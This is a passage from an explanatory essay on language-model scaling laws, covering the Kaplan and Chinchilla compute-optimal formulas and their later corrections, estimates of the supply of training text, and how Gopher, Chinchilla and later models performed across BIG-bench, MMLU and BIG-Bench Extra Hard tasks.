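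In an essay written after the interview, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to reach the next source of energy. He noted that the first AlphaGo began with human games and still became better than any human player. Andrej Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either, since evolution lets a zebra run soon after birth. He called pretraining a crude substitute for evolution. But he agreed with Sutton that people are involved in every stage of building a language model, from the text to the design of the tasks used in reward training, so it is doubtful whether the result follows the bitter lesson.

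Patel's route has worked so far. The strongest models of 2026 still start from human text, and their mathematical proofs show that starting there did not confine them to what people already knew. Sutton's prediction was about what comes next, and it remains open. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who won, but most of what people want from a general intelligence has no such rules for determining success.

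## How far the loss curves could be extrapolated

Sutton expected language models to run out of human text. How soon depends on how far the 2020 power laws hold and how much text models need to keep following them. The laws already pointed to a limit of some kind, because two of them make contradictory predictions at scales not far beyond GPT-3's.

### Where the 2020 formulas cross

Kaplan and colleagues found the contradiction themselves. Their data law sets the lowest loss that any network can reach with a given amount of text, and their advice on splitting a budget fixes how much text a network reads:

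D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27

with C in petaflop/s-days and D in tokens, each read once. Putting this into the data formula turns it into a second formula for compute:

Data law: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 = 2.12 × C^(−0.026)

Compute law: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 = 2.66 × C^(−0.050)

The compute law starts higher than the data law but falls faster. The two are equal at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, where the loss is 1.67 nats per token and the best network has 1.2 trillion parameters. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than any network could reach with the amount of text it would have read.

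These results agree with the published figures of roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, 10^12 parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats. The paper's figure of 10^12 tokens for the dataset fits less well. The formulas give about 250 billion tokens, and the data law gives a loss of 1.46 nats for a trillion. The crossing point is very uncertain because the lines are almost parallel. Elsewhere the paper estimates that the dataset grows as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens, and that small change moves the crossing to about 100,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. Kaplan and colleagues warned that it could lie an order of magnitude away in either direction.

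GPT-3 was already close:

| | GPT-3 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 3,640 | 11,000 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 250 billion |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.73 | 1.67 |

The contradiction arises because the recommended amount of training text grew too slowly. Larger networks can overfit, meaning they learn quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text. To prevent this, the team's own equation required about 3.5 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute, but their plan for spending the compute provided only 1.9 times as much.

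Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a network at the crossing point would have extracted all the reliable information in written language. The loss there, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, and GPT-3 would have been within a tenth of a nat of the lowest loss any model could reach. The conjecture had little evidence behind it. In October, Henighan and colleagues pointed out that two straight lines with different slopes have to cross somewhere, so the crossing alone did not support it.

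Henighan and colleagues offered a more modest explanation. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes through a text. The team plotted the loss during the first pass through the data for networks of increasing size, using small images and then the GPT-3 runs. The curves fell towards the data law as the networks grew. They suggested that near the crossing, a network would learn almost everything in one pass, and the compute law would bend to follow the data law from then on. The best split between parameters and text might then change.

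nostalgebraist explained the idea in November 2020 with a comparison to mining. A larger network is a more efficient machine for extracting ore, and up to GPT-3 it had been cheaper to improve the machine than to run it for longer. But no machine can extract more than all the ore, so eventually the only way to get more is to find a bigger quarry. He expected developers to start spending more of their compute on text and less on parameters. He also thought they would soon run out of it, since the filtered Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens and might as well be all the text there was. A noticeably smarter GPT-4 would therefore have to learn from something besides text.

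He was right about the shift towards data but far too pessimistic about the supply.

### Growing parameters and text together

In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the shift should have come much earlier. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of a compute budget in three ways. The exponents in the table show how fast the best number of parameters and tokens grows with compute:

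| Method | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths and find the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fix nine compute budgets, vary the size within each and find the lowest point | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fit one formula to all the final losses | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the network about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. The formula behind the third method is

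L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Unlike the 2020 formulas, this one can't contradict itself, because extra compute can lower the loss only through N or D.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters and saw more than four times as much text. The formula gives these losses:

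| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of text added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the text, so compute is well divided between them when a small proportional increase in either would lower the loss equally. Gopher was far from that point, since doubling its text would have lowered its loss by 0.04 nats, compared with 0.01 for doubling its parameters.

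Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests of ability and on each of 19 kinds of text from the Pile, a standard collection. Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text. Chinchilla also used an improved optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and this change alone lowered the loss in smaller networks. They ran a cleaner comparison with about a six-hundredth of the compute. They trained one network of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size recommended in 2020, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. Both used the same compute and settings, and the smaller network finished with the lower loss.

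The results in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) suggest a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the first of the paper's three methods, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was.

### What went wrong in 2020

The OpenAI team had measured its networks carefully, and researchers didn't work out why its advice was so far off until 2024. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final stretch at a low rate improves the loss considerably. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their runs. The loss partway through such a run is worse than the loss at the end of a shorter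 run with its own schedule, so their measurements made short runs look worse than they could have been.

This explanation is plausible, but later experiments don't support it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings. That hardly matters in a large network, where embeddings are a tiny share of the total, but many of their networks were very small. Using the configurations of the Chinchilla networks, Pearce and Song estimated the total as

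total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. This gives:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |

From the first row to the second, N increases tenfold but the total increases only 3.5 times. Among small networks, N therefore grows much faster than the network's real size, and the best N seems to rise steeply with compute.

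To test whether this was enough to explain the error, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 networks in OpenAI's size range, then analysed the curves without counting the embedding parameters. The exponent for parameters was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five networks with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Giving each run its own learning-rate schedule changed the exponent only slightly, and in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann's explanation requires.

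Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result on two collections of web text, then identified three causes and corrected them one at a time. The first was leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This is closely related to the embedding problem, since the last layer is also a large share of a small network. The second was the length of the warmup, the opening period when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network of 10 million parameters should read only 200 million tokens in all, so the small networks would have passed their ideal stopping point before the warmup ended. The third was that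 the optimiser's settings need to change with the size of the network. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Chinchilla's. They also found that carefully lowering the learning rate wasn't essential.

The two studies weigh the causes differently, but both find that OpenAI's measurements were biased at small sizes and that extrapolation turned this bias into a large error. The problem wasn't visible in the original plots, where the points lay on a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Extending that line led to the wrong recommendations for GPT-3 and the models patterned on it.

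### A mistake in the replacement

Chinchilla's formula had an error too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the constants from the third method imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a budget like Chinchilla's, while the other two methods imply about 20. The published margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

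DeepMind had not released the data, so Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, recovered it from a chart. They read the size and compute of each run from the position of its dot and the loss from the dot's colour. Fitting the formula again to 240 of these runs gave

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind's team confirmed what had gone wrong. The program that fitted the constants had averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up, and the smaller number made it stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper had made the fit worse still.

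With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the gap shrinks from 0.06 nats to 0.03. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters or doubling its text would now reduce the loss by the same amount, 0.017 nats, as should happen when compute is divided well between the two. With the old constants, adding text would still have reduced the loss much more than adding parameters.

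The important change for extrapolation is the rise in irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.25 nats above the irreducible loss in the old fit and 0.16 nats above it in the new one. Two fits to largely the same experiments thus differ by more than a third on how much further the loss could fall.

### A straight line or a curve

The floor makes a large difference when extrapolating far. Branwen had used the GPT-3 formula, which has no floor, to estimate that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss by 28 percent. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would be enough to train a network of 2.4 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 1.86, only 6 percent below Chinchilla's. The formula's old constants give a reduction of 8 percent.

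Both formulas fit the networks trained by then reasonably well. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the range, the slopes differed, and they thought that even smaller networks might be best for very large budgets. In May 2022 Branwen nevertheless wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent". He was right that progress had not stopped, but his extrapolation depended on the line being straight.

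A 6 percent drop in loss may still matter a great deal. It would remove 71 percent of the loss that a better model could remove, and Branwen thinks the last small reductions are the ones that require reasoning.

### Why there are power laws

Extrapolating a loss curve is safer with a theory of why it has that shape. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data manifold, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Suppose a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and learns a good answer for each. If the data vary in d directions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so roughly 2^d times as many parameters. The error then falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. On this theory, language would have a small exponent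 because text varies in so many ways.

In another theory, a model learns a long list of separate skills or facts, starting with the most common. If the k-th item contributes to the loss in proportion to k^(−1.34), the loss remaining after the model learns the first n items is proportional to n^(−0.34). If each item takes up about the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−0.34), which is the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for model size. A smooth loss curve could therefore be the sum of many small, sudden drops, one for each skill or fact learned.

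The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives an informal account in which a network learns simple correlations that occur all the time, then rarer and more complicated ones. In this account, learning stops when the network's capacity is full, when new data run out, or when the useful signal in each update becomes so faint that the network forgets as fast as it learns. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), argues that the power laws mainly reflect the data, provided the architecture is flexible enough, though its author is fairly uncertain about this.

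Power laws in the data are a plausible source of the power laws in the loss, but they may not be necessary. Word frequencies follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, and mathematicians have shown that in simpler kinds of model, a power law in the data produces one in the loss. However, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) got power laws in the loss from data that contain none. They made a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from point to point along links chosen at random. All the points are about equally common, and a good predictor needs to learn only which points are linked. Small Transformers trained on these sequences still improved along a power law towards a floor, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. For the results as the amount of data varied, the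 squared error of a power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

Basic statistics explains part of this. If someone just counted how often each step occurs, the avoidable part of their loss would fall in proportion to 1/D, because estimates from a random sample improve at that rate. The Transformers improved somewhat more slowly.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained networks on text of increasing complexity, from word pairs drawn at random with realistic frequencies, through the output of very small language models, to real web pages. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became more complex, while the exponent for data stayed close to 0.5. So the training data do seem to affect how steep the line is, as the blog post argues, although a line can appear even when the data contain no power law.

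They also criticised the Chinchilla formula, which has little theoretical backing and fitted their results worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. The network is better for estimating loss between measurements but harder to trust far outside them, because it assumes even less about the shape of the curve.

None of these theories predicts where the improvement ends. A prediction would require the dimension of language under the geometric theory, and the number of skills under the theory of skills. In the random network, the floor is known exactly because the experimenters built the source of the data, but nobody can calculate the entropy of human writing that way. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. The theories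 do make an abrupt halt less likely than a gradual approach to a floor, as long as the network and the supply of text keep growing.

### The supply of text

Chinchilla's rule made text the more pressing constraint. These are Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, from their first method, of how much a network should read:

| Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 205 billion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion |
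| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion |

Under the 2020 advice, developers could have trained a trillion-parameter model on about as much text as GPT-3 used. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens already included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 through DeepMind's main collection of web pages, but only about an eighth of the available code and a fifth of the news.

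In 2022, Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In June 2024, it revised its estimate and put the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate allowed for poor-quality pages and for training on the same text more than once. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, the largest would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

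Three hundred trillion tokens is more than 700 times nostalgebraist's figure of 410 billion, which counted only the pages that had survived OpenAI's filter. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would be enough for a network of 15 trillion parameters, trained with about 46,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.84 for such a network. That is only 0.02 nats above the floor, a gap smaller than the floor's own standard error of 0.03. If the formula holds, networks would have almost nothing left to learn from predicting public text by the time it ran out, but if the true floor is lower, they could still have a good deal to gain.

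In practice, developers may reach the limit sooner. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users has a reason to train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Training on the same text again helps for a while, but larger networks overfit it sooner. Developers can also add pictures, recordings, private documents or text generated by other models, but the formulas fitted to human web text don't show how much these would help.

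## Uneven gains across tasks in Gopher and BIG-bench

Someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would still not know what the model could do. Branwen expected the last small reductions in loss to bring reasoning, while nostalgebraist expected larger models to improve at routine language work but stay comparatively weak at abstract thought. In December 2021, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models*, which tested Gopher and five smaller models on 152 tasks. They found that size helped a great deal with knowledge and much less with mathematics and logic.

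### Separating size from data

The six models had 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained each on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code. The tasks were the 57 exam subjects of MMLU, 62 tasks from a large new collection called BIG-bench, 20 measurements of loss on different kinds of text, and 13 established tests of reading, fact-checking, trivia and common sense.

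Published results from other language models, including GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, were available for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100. Gopher differed from these models in training text as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smaller models in the Gopher family were trained on the same text as Gopher, so nearly all of the difference between them must come from the extra parameters and the extra compute that goes with them. Gopher did no better than the best smaller model on 16 of the 152 tasks. It improved on that model's score by up to 25 percent on 57 tasks and by more than 25 percent on 79.

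The RACE exam for high-school students shows how the two comparisons fit together. Guessing would score 25 percent:

| Model | Parameters | RACE-h score |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's sibling | 7.1 billion | 30.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 46.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 47.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 71.6% |

Training on DeepMind's text did little to improve the 7.1-billion-parameter model's exam score, and Megatron-Turing scored below Gopher despite having more parameters. Rae and colleagues concluded that the combination of scale and data was crucial. Their evidence for scale is sound, but their evidence for data is weaker because GPT-3's and Megatron-Turing's scores aren't comparable with Gopher's. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* pointed out a few months later that those two models were tested with a differently formatted prompt.

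### Knowledge and reasoning

Averaging the published scores by category gives the following picture. Accuracy is in percent, and the common-sense row covers only tasks from BIG-bench:

| Category | Tasks | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 29.9 | 73.4 | 43 |
| Social sciences | 12 | 31.0 | 71.2 | 40 |
| Medicine | 9 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 32 |
| Science and technology | 15 | 30.5 | 52.5 | 22 |
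| Reading comprehension | 16 | 44.9 | 59.2 | 14 |
| Common sense | 12 | 38.3 | 51.9 | 14 |
| Logical reasoning | 18 | 38.4 | 49.0 | 11 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 7 |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is plain, and it appears within subjects too. In high-school biology, accuracy rose from 29 to 71 percent, while in high-school physics, where more questions need a calculation, it rose only from 28 to 34. In high-school mathematics it went from 23.0 to 23.7 percent, still slightly worse than guessing. In abstract algebra it fell from 28 to 25. Somebody chatting with Gopher asked whether it knew the result of e^(iπ) + 1, and it answered that it was 2. (It is 0.)

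Gopher gained more than 40 points on the two RACE reading exams, but an average of 10 on the other 14 reading comprehension tasks, about as much as on logic. Rae and colleagues list reading comprehension among the areas where scale helped most, and DeepMind (2021) repeated this in its announcement, but that description fits the RACE exams and not the other 14 tasks as a group. Many of those 14 involve some reasoning about a text, such as spotting an invalid syllogism, so the label "reading" covers quite different abilities.

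Fact-checking was the other area the paper singled out. In the FEVER test, a model must label a claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. When models saw only the claim, accuracy rose steadily with size, mostly because larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones. They were no better at telling refuted claims from those that could not be settled. When the prompt included the relevant evidence, going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters made only a small difference, though it was enough for Gopher to outperform the best specially trained system. Rae and colleagues inferred that the larger models knew more facts but had not gained a deeper understanding of misinformation.

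Part of the 40-point leap in the humanities and social sciences may be a gain in handling multiple-choice exams. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 29.5 percent on MMLU as a whole, barely above guessing, but after seeing 64 examples it correctly answered 36 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, which is not multiple-choice. A model that knows that much trivia probably knows some sociology and marketing too, and had trouble with the exam format, which required it to read four options and give the letter of the right one. TriviaQA scores also rose fairly steadily with size, from 1 percent for the smallest model to 57 percent for Gopher.

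Gopher still scored a striking 60.0 percent on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9 percent. Participants in a forecasting competition had predicted, on average, that the best score would be 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023, so Gopher was at least six months ahead of their forecast.

Rae and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak gains in reasoning. The first is that the training objective itself favours facts, because mathematics is hard to compress and associations between facts are easier to learn. This is a problem for the compression argument, which requires a model to run out of easy facts before it runs out of compute. The second explanation is that a large enough model will eventually run out of easy facts. Poor reasoning would then be the main limit on its predictions, and new abilities would appear at scales beyond Gopher's. The two explanations predict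 the same scores up to Gopher's 280 billion parameters.

### Inside BIG-bench

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, was the widest part of the evaluation. It had more than 160 tasks when DeepMind used it and 204 in the version that Srivastava and colleagues described in 2022. The tasks include logic puzzles, physical intuition, proverbs, sarcasm and guessing what another person believes. People wrote or selected the questions by hand, and the benchmark has safeguards meant to keep them out of text scraped from the web.

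DeepMind used only English tasks with multiple-choice answers, and left out those that test long inputs or the way a model splits text into tokens. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Average accuracy over the 62 tasks rose at every step:

| Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 44 million | 34.4% |
| 117 million | 35.3% |
| 417 million | 36.8% |
| 1.4 billion | 37.8% |
| 7.1 billion | 41.3% |
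| 280 billion | 54.0% |

Up to 7.1 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 3 points. Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion, each tenfold increase added about 8. Progress on this measure therefore sped up, even though the loss showed diminishing returns. DeepMind trained no models between those two sizes, so the scores don't show whether the change was gradual.

The average also hides tasks that behaved in completely different ways:

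| Task | 44M | 117M | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 17.6 | 23.2 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 66.5 | 88.7 |
| Naming a figure of speech | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 52.7 |
| Deciding whether directions lead back to the start | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Working out when someone was free, from a schedule | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 19.0 |

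The small models' scores were enough to extrapolate the top row, but not the jump on figures of speech, where five models got almost nothing right and the sixth got half. The debate over emergent abilities is about how much of such a jump is real and how much comes from the way researchers score the task. The bottom two rows are a more direct problem for the scaling hypothesis, because the tasks are easy for people, yet a 6,000-fold increase in model size made no difference to the score on one and lowered it on the other.

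Many tasks are very small, so their individual scores are less reliable than averages over a whole category. Every model's score on a set of reading passages from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, is a multiple of 1/22, so the test apparently had only 22 questions. Gopher's drop to 27 percent, from its smaller sibling's 50 percent, would then be a difference of five answers. Its rise from 14 to 59 percent on a test of logical arguments would be a difference of ten.

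*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models outscored the average human rater on 65 percent of BIG-bench tasks. But the average rater can be a low standard. On MMLU, people recruited online averaged 34.5 percent, which every model as large as GPT-3 beat, while experts in each subject would score an estimated 89.8 percent. The remaining third of BIG-bench tasks is more informative, because there the models couldn't match people who had no special knowledge.

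### Wording, truthfulness and bias

Scores also depended on the prompt. Rae and colleagues tested the models on four BIG-bench tasks without any examples in the prompt. Gopher averaged 50.4 percent, compared with 41.5 for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. With five examples, Gopher's average rose to 68.6, a gain about twice as large as the one from using 40 times more parameters. The best of the T0 models, much smaller networks that other researchers had fine-tuned on instructions, came within 4 points of Gopher when neither had examples. Four small tasks can't support a general rule, but they show that a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

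On TruthfulQA, a change of model and method reversed the apparent effect of scale. The benchmark asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. In several earlier families of models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, larger versions did worse, presumably because they were better at reproducing what people write. In DeepMind's tests, larger models did better, even when the team changed the prompt or hid the answer options. TruthfulQA's creators chose the questions to trip up GPT-3, which explains its low score but not the trend in the other families. Gopher answered 29.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without examples, against 22.6 percent for guessing, and was the first model to do clearly better than chance in this format.

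A better predictor might be expected to learn social bias from biased text. To measure this bias, the team gave the models openings of the form "The [occupation] was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Changing "was" to "is" or using different gendered words changed the result, which suggests that the measure is too fragile to support a conclusion in either direction.

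In a second test, the models had to identify which person a pronoun referred to in sentences that either fitted or contradicted stereotypes about jobs. For female pronouns, Gopher was right 76 percent of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 67 percent when it didn't. Chinchilla raised these figures to 83 and 77 percent, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 6. For male pronouns, the gap stayed at 17.5 points.

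Larger models were more sensitive to context, so the effect of size on toxic language depended on the prompt. If the prompt was rude or hateful, larger models were more likely to continue with toxic text, though the effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. If the prompt set up a conversation with a respectful assistant, toxicity tended to fall slightly as the models grew. Without a prompt, size made no difference. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments, a task on which the small ones did no better than chance.

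### More text for the same compute

The simplest explanation for Gopher's poor reasoning is that it was trained on too little text. Rae and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own data. On a logarithmic plot, the losses of the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell on a straight line, but Gopher's loss was noticeably above it on many kinds of text. They thought either Gopher was undertrained or the power law was starting to fail. They also found that the number format they had used to store the two largest models' parameters had slightly slowed those models' learning.

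Chinchilla, the smaller model that DeepMind trained on more text with about the same compute, settled most of this. On the same 62 BIG-bench tasks it scored 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4, and it did worse on only four of them. On MMLU it reached 67.6 percent in March 2022, beating the forecast for June 2023. The gains by category, in points, can be set beside those from enlarging the model:

| Category | From 7.1 billion parameters to Gopher | From Gopher to Chinchilla |
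|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 43 | 9 |
| Reading comprehension | 14 | 11 |
| Common sense | 14 | 9 |
| Logical reasoning | 11 | 11 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 2 |

In logical reasoning, spending the same compute differently helped as much as making the model 40 times larger had. On putting items in a logical order, for example, accuracy went from 36 to 64 percent, and on picking the odd word out of a list, from 33 to 71. So Gopher's results greatly understated what a predictor trained with that much compute could do, and DeepMind's statement that scale did little for logic and common sense was partly a finding about one badly proportioned model. (Some of the improvement may come from Chinchilla's better optimiser.)

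Undertraining can't be the whole explanation, though. Chinchilla averaged 38 percent in mathematics. It did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic, even though its designers had changed how it split text into tokens, partly to help with mathematical notation. On the directions task it scored 52.6 percent, still close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and it did no better at judging whether syllogisms were valid. Unlike the odd-one-out task, these tasks depend on carrying out several steps in order.

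### Room to work things out

Rae and colleagues noticed this themselves. In BIG-bench's classification, the categories that scale helped least included arithmetic and tasks with several steps. But their testing method didn't let the model write out intermediate steps, because the program compared the probabilities of the possible answers immediately after showing the question. They chose this method because it measures the probabilities that training adjusts, while letting a model write freely also tests the procedure that picks its words.

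Having to answer immediately severely limits a Transformer on problems with several steps, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token and must fit the whole solution into one pass through its layers. A person deciding whether a walk of ten turns leads back to the start would keep track of the position after each turn. A model can do the same only if it writes each position down, so that it can use that text to work out the next one.

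*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested prompts whose examples include the working as well as the answers. The largest model tested was PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had just trained. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, PaLM's accuracy rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent with no change to its parameters. According to the paper, the technique helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and enlarging the model has so far made little difference to the score.

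A different prompt revealed the most ability on the tasks where scores had stayed flattest as models grew. Those flat scores had looked like evidence that scale couldn't teach the skills involved. But the prompt required a large model, which means that scale had been adding something that didn't show up when models were asked directly.

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues applied the technique to BIG-Bench Hard, a set they assembled from the BIG-bench tasks that models still failed. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how they selected the tasks. They dropped tasks with more than three parts or fewer than 103 questions, tasks without scores from human raters, tasks that a program couldn't mark by multiple choice or exact match, and tasks on which any model had already beaten the average rater. That left 23 tasks. Some are mostly about language, such as working out a date from a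 short description, and others resemble small computer programs, such as evaluating a chain of "and", "or" and "not".

When asked for the answer directly, GPT-3, PaLM and Google's other large models all scored below the average rater on these tasks, because the selection had excluded every task where a model did better. Prompts with worked steps then raised the scores considerably. Almost any new method will look good on tasks chosen for past failures, because some of those failures were bad luck. But luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent gain on multi-step problems from a method designed for them.

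*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* replaced the worked solutions in the prompts with ones whose reasoning was wrong, and scores on BIG-Bench Hard rose by a similar amount. The models can't have learned sound logic from these examples, which seem only to have prompted them to write out intermediate steps, using reasoning learned in pretraining. The result resembles the earlier finding that random labels hardly hurt few-shot accuracy, and it supports the view that ordinary prompts had failed to draw out an ability the models already had. It also gives some reason to doubt that the steps a model writes always explain how it reached its answer.

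The claim that scale doesn't teach reasoning therefore holds only in a narrower form. Up to 2022, making a language model larger did little to help it solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps, and training it on more text helped little more. Larger models did get better at solving such problems when they wrote out the steps. nostalgebraist had argued against scaling partly on the grounds that prompted tests measure a model's abilities poorly, but here that point supports scaling.

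### The harder successors

BIG-Bench Hard was a useful test for about two years. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent, too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Researchers at Google DeepMind responded with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks include long chains of inference, arithmetic with times and dates, geometry, finding mistakes in an argument, and understanding jokes.

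In its first results, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8 percent and the best reasoning model 44.8 percent. These are harmonic means, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. A model that gets 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. This makes the measure useful for judging whether progress is uneven, because a model can't make up for failing at one kind of reasoning by excelling at another. The gap between the two models also suggests a cause other than size, most likely the reasoning model's training on rewards.

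Small models still do very poorly on the test. *ReSyn* (2026), a study of training on automatically generated reasoning problems, used it to test models of about 7 billion parameters. Before the extra training, its model did worse than a program that always gave each task's most common answer. After the training, the model scored 14.3 percent, about a quarter more than before, and beat that program on 7 of the 23 tasks, up from 3.

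Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 74.4 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the top result on LLM Stats' public leaderboard, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. As late as September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) described even the strongest reasoning models as getting only modest scores on the benchmark, but that description is out of date. The leaderboard covers only nine models, and the 74.4 percent may be an ordinary average, in which case it isn't directly comparable with the 44.8 percent of 2025. But Gemma 4 31B has about a ninth of Gopher's parameters, so Gopher's trouble with this kind of reasoning in 2021 wasn't a shortage of parameters.

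## Whether abilities can be predicted from the loss

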